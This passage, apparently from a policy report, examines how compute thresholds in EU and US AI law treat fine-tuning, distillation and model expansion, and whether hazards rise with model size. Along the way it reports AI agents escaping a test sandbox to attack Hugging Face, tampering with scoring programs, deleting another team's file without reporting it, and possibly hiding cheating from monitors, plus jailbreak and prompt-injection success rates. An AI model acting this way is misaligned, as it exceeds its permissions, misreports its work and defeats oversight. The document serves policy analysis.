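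Some modifications below the one-third threshold are very powerful. The reasoning training behind o1 added less than a tenth of the original compute, and the reasoning training behind R1-Zero added about a fifth, so an outside company that had done either would not have become a provider under the rule.

The rule can also leave a model above the threshold with nobody clearly responsible for it. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, is over the European threshold, but the company does not become the provider because it has added only 22%, less than the required one-third. The original developer did not make the new version and may not know that it exists. The Commission could still intervene, since the guidelines are not binding and their one-third figure is only indicative.

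A company that does not know the original model's compute, and cannot estimate it, must use a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. For the 400-billion-parameter teacher in the example, a company that knows the compute becomes a provider after adding 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while one that doesn't becomes a provider after about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a tenth as much.

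Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They look for the smallest improvement that is distinguishable from chance, which they put at a 2% fall in loss. If loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.15), that takes

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up. R1-Zero would pass this test, but o1 still would not. The calculation assumes that fine-tuning improves a model at the same rate as more pretraining, and for reasoning models that is badly wrong. Their reason for not counting all fine-tuning is practical. At the end of 2024, the platform Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone, and tracking them all would overwhelm a regulator.

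### Growing a small model into a larger one

Model expansion turns a small trained model into a larger one. The developer copies the small model's parameters into part of the larger model, adds new parameters for the rest, and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained.

Pistillo and Villalobos collect estimates that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. The top figure comes from an image model. In the same study, the savings were 39% and 60% for the two language models. These models were very small, and the savings may differ at the frontier.

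Under the European guidelines, a new model's training compute includes the compute used to train any existing parameters that the developer merges into it or uses as its starting point. A developer therefore can't stay below a threshold by training a small model and then enlarging it. The result is probably the same under the American laws, since enlarging a model and training it further looks like a material modification.

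Expansion still saves compute when all the stages are added up. If it halves the compute, a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP from scratch takes 7.5 × 10^25 in total and stays below the American threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU. This seems arbitrary, because expansion is one of many ways to train a model more efficiently, and no law lowers its threshold for a better architecture or cleaner data. Distillation is different because someone actually used the compute to train the teacher, and the student benefits from it.

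### Proposed accounting rules

Pistillo and Villalobos offer two solutions for distilled models. The first would cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, even if the developer never releases the teacher. In the example, this would cover the student in the EU but not in the United States, because the teacher is just below the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The second would divide the thresholds for distilled models by ten, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. It would not cover the student in either place, because the student's own compute is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

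Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count everything a developer spends on a project, including abandoned training runs and the training of any teacher model. They point to DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the training of R1, the model from which DeepSeek had distilled part of V3's ability. But adding R1's full training cost would count the same pretraining twice, because DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's own base model.

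They would make two main exemptions. Compute used purely to reduce risks to society would not count, so that developers have no reason to skimp on that work. The compute behind open models and data that a developer gets free from others would also be exempt, partly because it is often impossible to trace and partly because everyone already has access to those models and data. If the teacher in the example were another company's open-weight model, the student's total would be 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP, because the compute used to run the teacher would still count. If the developer had trained the teacher itself, the total would be at least 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP. To stop companies from releasing a teacher just to exempt it, regulators could still count anything the same developer had released in the previous six months or so.

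This is stricter than the Commission's approach, which leaves out the teacher's training, exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data. It also more accurately reflects the compute used to develop a model, but it depends on records that a developer has only for its own work.

### Teachers behind a paid interface

A developer who distills another company's model through a paid interface usually cannot know how much compute was used to train that model, because the owner rarely publishes the figure. Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates based on the market price of compute. They would also add a separate threshold for cost, because an auditor can check what a developer paid.

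If the teacher's owner charged $1 per million tokens, the 15 trillion tokens in the example would cost $15 million. At $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, that price implies 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice the true figure of 1.2 × 10^25, because it also covers the owner's profit and other costs. This error is much larger than the Commission's 30% margin. The price of the outputs is also almost no help in estimating the compute used to train the teacher, which is the largest of the three amounts. The Commission avoids this part of the problem by not counting the teacher's training, but that leaves out most of the compute.

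Some developers may also want to hide that they used a teacher model at all. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

If DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, as it has been accused of doing, the training compute of DeepSeek's models understates what went into them. Neither company can correct the figure, because DeepSeek doesn't know how much compute OpenAI used, and OpenAI may not know which models were distilled from its own. A company that builds on someone else's model may know even less. Anyone who fine-tunes a Qwen model, for example, may not know how much compute the original training took, because Alibaba has not published it.

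## Which hazards rise, fall or peak with model size

Even an exact count of compute would identify the most dangerous models only if the hazard of a single use rose with compute. It probably does for some hazards, such as cyberattacks and biological threats, since models have become more skilled in these areas as they have become more capable. Larger models are also more persuasive, but the effect is small, and post-training matters more. Rates of cheating differ so much between developers and model generations that nobody can yet tell how much size contributes. Almost all the direct evidence that hazards peak at mid-size comes from artificial test questions given to models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Nobody appears to have measured such a peak for a harm that the compute laws target.

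Hazard, the expected harm from one use, is the product of two quantities:

h = r × s

Here r is the chance that the model does something harmful in that use, and s is the average harm when it does. A more capable model can usually do more damage, so s tends to rise with compute. But r may fall, for instance if developers train their largest models more carefully. Suppose a small model does something harmful in 40% of uses and causes 1 unit of harm each time. A mid-size model does so in 30% of uses and causes 10 units, and a frontier model does so in 2% and causes 50. Their hazards (r × s) are 0.4, 3 and 1, so the mid-size model is the most dangerous. If the frontier model's rate were 10%, its hazard would be 5, and hazard would rise with size across all three models.

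### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Cyberattack skill is the clearest case of a hazard that rises with capability. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that these skills are improving quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the sandbox meant to keep them offline and attacked Hugging Face, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Weaker models might have been just as likely to try to break out, but they would probably have failed.

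This is stronger evidence about capability than about compute, because algorithms and later training also improve from one year's models to the next.

The best evidence on biological weapons comes from a laboratory study. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind common in gene therapy. Participants had no protocols and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant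 ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial found no significant benefit, but nine successes are too few to rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by about three quarters.

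The trial showed signs of a smaller effect. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, added after the trial, estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Small gains can compound over a long procedure. If help raised the success rate on each of three independent tasks by a quarter, the chance of completing all three would nearly double (1.25^3 is 1.95).

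Novices gained much more from AI on tasks done entirely on a computer than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as a 4.16-fold improvement, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. In the laboratory, the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

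Both studies compare people who had frontier models with people who had none, rather than comparing models of different sizes, so they provide little evidence about how the hazard changes with model size. Their results would be consistent with a hazard that stays low until a model can guide someone through a whole procedure and then rises quickly. The trial also tested models from the summer of 2025, and later models may help more.

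A model must also agree to help. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by an AI security company, measures how often one attempt at tricking a model gets help with biological weapons. The rate was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates look low, but an attacker can keep trying. If q is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

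1 − (1 − q)^n

An attacker who succeeds on 2.9% of attempts has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts, and at 6.2% that takes only 11. The attacker's true chances may be higher because, according to Faisal, Gray Swan found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. Unless the developer notices and blocks the account, a determined attacker will probably get an answer from any of these models, and the harm then depends mostly on how good the answer is. For this kind of misuse, hazard should therefore rise with capability even if the largest models have the best safeguards.

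### Questions that mid-size models get wrong

Experiments, mostly from 2022 and 2023, give some support to the idea that mid-size models might be worse than both smaller and larger ones. This work began with the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organizers received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11, after testing them on several families of models trained with between 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP.

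One winning task asks a model to round numbers, for example to choose whether 93,786.33378597 to two significant digits is 94,000, which is correct, or 93,786.33, which has two decimal places. The smallest models guess and are right half the time. Many larger ones do worse because they consistently round to decimal places.

Another task asks whether a bet was a good decision. The model first sees ten examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. It then has to judge a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, which the bettor happened to win. The expected value is

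0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −$46.70

so the bet was a bad one. Small models again guess. At around 10^22 FLOP, models begin to answer wrongly more often than chance, apparently because they have learned from the examples to judge a bet by its outcome.

Tests on larger models soon showed that accuracy does not always keep falling with scale. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the same 11 tasks to Google's PaLM models, with 1 billion to 540 billion parameters. The largest took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly five times as much as any model in the contest. As the models grew, accuracy fell and then recovered on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one.

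Their explanation is that each task contains an easier "distractor task", such as rounding to decimal places, that leads to the wrong answer. Small models can't do either task, so they guess. Mid-size models can do the distractor task, so they do worse than chance. Large models can recognize the real task and do it.

For a question with two options, let t be the chance that a model does the true task, which gives the right answer, and d the chance that it does the distractor task, which gives the wrong one. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time. Its accuracy is then

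t + (1 − t − d)/2 = 1/2 + (t − d)/2

As an illustration, a small model with t and d both at zero scores 50%, a mid-size model with t = 0.1 and d = 0.6 scores 25%, and a large one with t = 0.8 and d = 0.1 scores 85%. Wei and colleagues call the explanation speculative and did not test it. McKenzie and colleagues think it fits some of the tasks, including the rounding and betting ones. They find it harder to predict results on tasks where a model has to override something it has memorized, such as a famous quotation with a changed ending.

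The dip also depends on how researchers ask the question. When Wei and colleagues added a single solved example, accuracy on the four tasks where it had kept falling either dipped and then recovered as models grew, or stayed flat. Asking the models to reason step by step helped further, and accuracy on several tasks then rose steadily with size. Reasoning models do this by default, so they may avoid many of these mistakes at any size.

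Recovery was often incomplete, and on several tasks the largest PaLM model still scored no better than the smallest. One of the contest's tasks tested prompt injection, in which text that a model is processing contains instructions it should not follow. On that task, some model families showed the opposite pattern, first improving with size and then getting worse. The hazard there would be highest in the smallest and largest models and lowest in mid-sized ones.

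All of these models used less than 10^25 FLOP, so a law with the European or the American threshold would have exempted the ones at the bottom of the dip. Governor Newsom worried about this kind of gap. But a wrong answer about rounding is much less serious than a catastrophe, and McKenzie and colleagues awarded none of the contest's larger prizes, partly because no entry convincingly demonstrated serious real-world consequences.

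Evidence from newer models is limited. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, still illustrates inverse scaling with the contest's tasks. The most direct follow-up is *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), which found 115 problems in standard tests on which larger models did worse. These problems made up 3.9% to 11.3% of the total, depending on the test. Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48–68% on them, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41–54%.

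The researchers call this a very large effect, but they measured it only on problems where larger models did worse, so it was bound to look large. In every test, at least 88% of the problems did not show the pattern. Where it did appear, the largest models tended to do worst, so these results don't support a peak at medium model sizes either.

A related problem can arise after training. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models become less accurate when they spend more computation on an answer, as they do when a customer lets them think for longer.

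### Confident wrong answers

A model that declines to answer does less harm than one that gives a convincing wrong answer. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Where the compute is known, it ranges from 6.4 × 10^20 to 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. They asked the models to add numbers, solve anagrams, answer questions on geography and science, and transform text such as lists and schedules. They classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant (the model did not really answer).

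Larger models gave more correct answers, as expected. They did not give fewer incorrect ones. Among models without any later training, the share of incorrect answers actually rose with compute, because avoidant responses fell faster than correct ones rose. To see the pattern more clearly, the researchers calculated

i / (a + i)

where i is the number of incorrect responses and a the number of avoidant ones. This is the share of failures in which the model gives a wrong answer instead of none. Suppose a small model gives 20 correct, 20 incorrect and 60 avoidant responses to 100 questions, and a large one gives 60, 35 and 5. The large model is three times as likely to be right, but its share rises from 25% to 87.5%, and a user who trusts every answer will end up with 35 false beliefs instead of 20.

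Volunteers who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, including on questions they considered difficult. They caught errors fairly reliably only on easy sums and a range of anagrams, which anyone can check.

The hazard in this study rises with scale, which suits a compute threshold. But many of the small models' avoidant responses were text that nobody could interpret as an answer, rather than signs of caution. Later training also made a large difference, because it got rambling models to answer questions, and developers had often penalized answers that sounded uncertain. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers could instead train models to decline when they are likely to be wrong. Their study did not include reasoning models or models that use tools, which may behave differently.

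### Persuasion

Persuasion is one of the few hazards for which researchers have varied model size while keeping the later training the same. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that tried to change their minds, and rated it again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

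The researchers gave open-weight models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters the same training for conversation. Each tenfold increase in compute made these models 1.83 points more persuasive, which corresponds to a difference of nearly 7 points between the smallest model (about 7 × 10^21 FLOP) and the largest (about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP). Across all the models in the study, a tenfold increase added 1.59 points. Among the models that companies had trained in their own ways, it added only 0.32 points, and the uncertainty was large enough that the true effect could have been zero or negative.

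The third experiment compared four commercial models. The compute figures are estimates.

| Model | Estimated pretraining compute (FLOP) | Average change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 10.51 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.05 |

If these estimates are right, the American threshold would have covered GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 but not the most persuasive model. The two versions of GPT-4o probably had the same pretraining, yet in a direct comparison the newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to get the same improvement from size alone.

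Much of the persuasive effect seems to come from the amount of information a model provides. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. When told to focus on facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims in a conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Later training can lead a model to make more of these claims without making it larger.

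Later training can also make a model's claims less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. Among models given the same later training, larger ones made more accurate claims, but this did not hold among commercial models. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, released more than two years earlier, had a share of accurate claims about 13 points higher than GPT-4.5's.

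Hackenburg and colleagues also made the small Llama model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, which had used roughly 50 times as much compute. They had the small model write at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to choose the most persuasive one, which raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. They conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. But the second model was a modified GPT-4o, so the complete system was not small. The experiment doesn't show whether a small model could choose the replies equally well.

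### Cheating by AI agents

Agents sometimes cheat to complete a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Gray Swan tested 20 models for this in 25 scenarios and published the results in December 2026. According to Faisal, the scenarios covered 11 environments, and the company ran each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

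| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Nobody outside Google can say how much of the gap of almost 55 points between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon is due to size, because Google has not published the compute for either model. Google uses the name Flash for its faster, cheaper models, so the two may differ in size, but they also belong to different generations, and their training probably differed in many ways.

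Other comparisons in the table suggest that generation and training matter a lot. The rate for Anthropic's Opus models fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between version 5 and version 5.5. Grok 4.7 had the second-highest rate, though it is unlikely to be a small model, since outside estimates put both Grok 3 and Grok 4 above 10^26 FLOP. The open-weight models also did badly. They came from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Small differences in the table may mean nothing, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

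A cleaner test would compare models of several sizes from the same developer, with the same training data and post-training, and report the compute used for each. Hackenburg and colleagues ran nearly this test for persuasion. Researchers could use open-weight models to run it for cheating, but they would first have to train the models as agents, which costs more than training them for conversation.

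Faisal describes Anthropic research, published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A developer that accidentally rewards cheating may therefore make its model more hazardous without adding much compute.

The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was much weaker. Attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against it 94.3% of the time.

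The rate of cheating is also only one factor, r, in h = r × s. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, so it is more hazardous unless Neon's cheating does at least eight times as much harm each time. That is possible if Neon is much more capable. AISI found cheating in every frontier model it tested on cybersecurity tasks and, according to The Decoder, warned that the consequences could grow with capability even if the rate stays the same. More capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect.

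AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It did not instruct any model to cheat. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions, and because the monitor can miss cheating, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. If larger models hide their cheating better, a monitor will miss more of it, and cheating could appear to fall with size when it doesn't.

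### Distilled and specialized models

A peak in risk below the frontier seems most plausible for distilled models, because a student model can gain much of its teacher's ability without its teacher's safety training. Whether the student refuses dangerous requests depends partly on its training examples. It may learn to refuse if they include dangerous requests that the teacher refused, but a developer who asks the teacher only about mathematics and programming will collect no such examples.

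A student model could be more or less hazardous than its teacher. Suppose hazard is the amount of harm a model can do multiplied by how often it agrees to dangerous requests. A student that can do half as much harm as its teacher but agrees three times as often is 1.5 times as hazardous. If it agrees only 1.5 times as often, it is 0.75 times as hazardous.

Researchers could test the effect of distillation directly by giving the same dangerous requests and factual questions to a teacher model, its student, and an undistilled model of the student's size. Without the third model, they could not tell whether a difference came from distillation or from the student being smaller. Gray Swan's results for open-weight models can't settle this, because it is often unclear which of them learned from a stronger model, and the tracker does not give their sizes.

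In their persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained two Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, which had included GPT-4o. This training resembles distillation. The Llama models' share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, and their persuasiveness hardly changed. So learning from another model's outputs doesn't necessarily make a model less honest. However, the result averages a small model and a very large one, and it doesn't cover refusals.

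The way risk changes with size in chatbots is a poor guide to specialized models. A model trained only on protein or DNA sequences uses all its compute on one subject, so it may be more useful for a dangerous biological task than a much larger general model. President Biden's executive order accounted for this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for such models. They may not be able to help a novice, though. Many participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues struggled with practical laboratory work, which a sequence model would not teach them.

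The risk from models that generate abusive images probably follows yet another curve. An image generator doesn't need to plan or write code to make a sexual image of a real person. Once its images are convincing, more compute probably adds little to the harm from each one. The training images and filters then matter more, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the filters.

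## How price and number of users change total harm

A cheap model can do more total harm than the frontier model of its day because people use it more. Nobody has counted harmful uses model by model, so it is unclear how common this is. A small chance of a catastrophe can also outweigh a great deal of ordinary harm, so the ranking of models depends on whether a law aims to prevent catastrophes or ordinary harm.

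### An invented example

For deliberate misuse, the total harm from a model in a year is

H = a × q × s

where a is the number of attempts, q the chance that an attempt succeeds and s the average harm from a success. Safeguards lower q, because an attempt fails if the model refuses to help. It also fails if the help is too poor to work. The product q × s is the hazard of a single attempt.

The figures below are invented.

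| Model | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Hazard per attempt | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 10,000 | 1% | $20,000 | $200 | $2 million |
| Mid-size, open-weight | 400,000 | 5% | $10,000 | $500 | $200 million |
| Tiny | 500,000 | 0.1% | $2,000 | $2 | $1 million |

The mid-size model does 100 times as much harm as the frontier model. It has 40 times as many attempts, and each is 2.5 times as hazardous because its safeguards are weaker. If its safeguards were as good as the frontier model's, each attempt would be half as hazardous as one on the frontier model, but it would still do $40 million of harm, 20 times as much as the frontier model. The tiny model has the most attempts but does the least harm, so a low price leads to large total harm only if the model is also good enough to succeed fairly often.

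Suppose the frontier model also has a 0.1% chance each year of enabling a catastrophe that costs $500 billion, and the other two models are too weak to do so. This adds an expected $500 million a year to the frontier model's total, raising it to $502 million, well above the mid-size model's.

In 999 years out of 1,000, the catastrophe does not happen, and the mid-size model does 100 times as much damage as the frontier model. The ranking of the two models reverses at a yearly chance of catastrophe of about 0.04%, and nobody can tell from experience whether a real model's chance is above or below that. A consumer protection agency would still worry most about the mid-size model. The American AI laws address single catastrophic incidents, so on these numbers it would make sense for them to focus on frontier models.

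### How price affects the number of attempts

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given level, and about 4.7-fold a year two years later.

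Lower prices can make new kinds of misuse profitable. Suppose a scam conversation costs 30 cents in model fees, and one conversation in 1,000 brings in $200. The scammer takes in an average of 20 cents per conversation, so the scam loses money. If the price falls 13-fold, each conversation costs about 2 cents and the same scam makes a profit. The number of attempts could then jump from almost none to a great many. But if model fees are only a small part of the scammer's costs, cheaper models will make little difference.

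Economists describe the response of use to price with an elasticity, ε. If use is proportional to p^(−ε), where p is the price, a model that costs one-twentieth as much gets 20^ε times the use. Suppose it also does one-fifth as much harm per use. It then does more harm in total whenever

20^ε > 5

which requires ε to be above about 0.54. At that elasticity, a tenfold price cut raises use only about 3.4-fold, so use need not grow nearly as fast as price falls.

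There seems to be no published estimate of ε for harmful uses, but ordinary use has grown as prices have fallen. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) examines OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's weekly volume rose more than 13,000-fold, from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. The paper estimates that the price at constant quality fell by about 70% a year, or roughly 25-fold over that period. Much of the growth must have causes other than lower prices, since the models improved and the marketplace became more popular.

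Estimates of the price fall also vary a lot. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that list prices per token, adjusted for capability, fell only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. Zhu averages over the whole market, while Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a given score. Someone planning thousands of attempts would look for the cheapest model that works, so Roodman and Bye's measure is more relevant here. However, it covers benchmark questions, and real misuse may take long tasks with many retries. Zhu could not establish any fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task, though the data on this were too thin to test the 13-fold figure.

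Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. If that cost also fell 13-fold in a year, it would drop below $80, but nobody has shown that the cost of this kind of work falls as fast as the cost of answering benchmark questions.

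### How quickly capabilities spread

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 31 billion parameters scored 53 on a general index of ability in July 2025, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1 the previous December. The lag in practical use may be longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

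More recent estimates cover open-weight models of any size, many of which need far more than a gaming graphics card to run. Epoch AI estimated that they lagged the best closed models by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In cyberattack skills, the lag was 6–7 months as of October 2026.

A compute threshold exempts nearly every model that people can run at home. The largest models in Epoch AI's study of gaming cards had about 33 billion parameters. By the standard formula, a model of that size would need about 50 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about 500 trillion to reach the American one.

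The spread of open-weight models is usually measured by downloads, and most downloads are of small models. Among Hugging Face models that declare a size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those with more than 100 billion for about 1%, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research. *The ATOM Report* (2026), in a snapshot from May 2026, lists 206.8 million downloads for a Qwen3 model with 2 billion parameters and 175 million for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion.

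The typical downloaded model is still tiny, but a few very large models pull up the mean. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* singles out DeepSeek's large models as surprisingly successful.

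These figures don't show that small open-weight models do the most harm. Many of the smallest ones only sort text or describe images, so most of the downloads may belong in the bottom row of the invented example. Download counts are also a poor measure of use. Some copies may never be used, a company may serve a million customers from a single copy, and an automated system may download the same model repeatedly.

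One user can also do a great deal of harm with a simple system. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) gives the example of the Dutch tax agency, which used a basic risk-scoring algorithm to look for benefits fraud. The algorithm discriminated against minorities and low-income families. People it wrongly flagged faced unjust debt collection and separation from their families, and some died by suicide. In the formula, a would be the number of families the agency checked and q the chance of a wrongful accusation. No compute threshold could sensibly cover such a small system. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, which suit this kind of harm better.

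### Why released weights are hard to control

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and answers, close a suspicious customer's account and fix a flaw for all users at once. It can also withdraw the model. Zhang and colleagues find that developers typically stop serving a version after about sixteen months.

None of this works once people have downloaded a model's weights (its trained parameters). Weights are ordinary files, so a copy is as good as the original, works without an internet connection and can be copied again. Existing copies keep working even if the developer removes the model from a download site. A corrected version protects only against people who choose to install it, and someone who wants to misuse the model has no reason to.

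Safeguards are weaker for the same reason. The company's filters and account checks stay on its servers, so they don't cover a downloaded model. The downloaded model keeps any refusals the developer trained into it, but the user can change how it behaves by altering its parameters.

A regulator that discovers a danger after release can order a company to shut down a hosted service, but it cannot recall weights already on thousands of computers. Open-weight models therefore have to be tested before release, but a compute threshold exempts most of them at that stage. Waiting until a model has many users would be too late, and nobody can reliably count the people who run a downloaded copy.

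### How much harm small models add

Defenders of size thresholds can reply that most people use strong models, even if download figures suggest otherwise. Zhang and colleagues find that ten model versions account for 88% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in the median week. A frontier version loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, mostly to newer models from rivals. Customers who can easily switch evidently choose the more capable models, and people with harmful aims may do the same.

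This is only partial support. Measuring by revenue gives extra weight to expensive models, and the figures leave out free versions and models that people run on their own hardware. The strongest models are not always the largest, and companies rarely disclose the size of the models behind their popular chat services. Customers also stay with older models when those are good enough. A frontier version's share of use halves in nine weeks for programming but takes seven months for role-play, and for translation it doesn't fall at all. Writing scam messages in bulk may be more like translation than programming, so scammers may also keep using older models.

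Another reply is that small models add little to what people could already do, since criminals had search engines, message templates and translation software before chatbots. If 90% of the successful attempts with the mid-size model in the example would have succeeded anyway, the model adds $20 million of harm instead of $200 million. That is still ten times the frontier model's ordinary harm, even if none of the frontier model's harm would have happened without it. The two models add equal harm only if 99% of the mid-size model's successful attempts would have succeeded anyway.

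Small models may also be less useful than their scores imply. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It suspects that below some size, no amount of distillation can produce a strong general agent.

So far there is little sign of a surge in everyday cybercrime. Polls from June and September 2026, reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is a short time, and polls of individuals would miss attacks on companies. They also can't separate the effects of small models from those of large ones.

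### Early warning from frontier models

Even if small models cause most of the harm, regulators have a reason to examine the largest ones first. If frontier models gain a dangerous capability before small ones do, testing frontier models shows regulators what will soon be cheap and widely available. Epoch AI expects that, if current trends hold, any capability that exists today will soon cost very little.

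Critics use the same trend as an argument against thresholds. After the veto of SB 1047, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* pointed out that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months of its release. It concluded that governments should build institutions able to cope with widely available AI instead of assuming that they can control it. But those institutions would need to know which capabilities are about to become widely available, and they can learn this from tests of frontier models.

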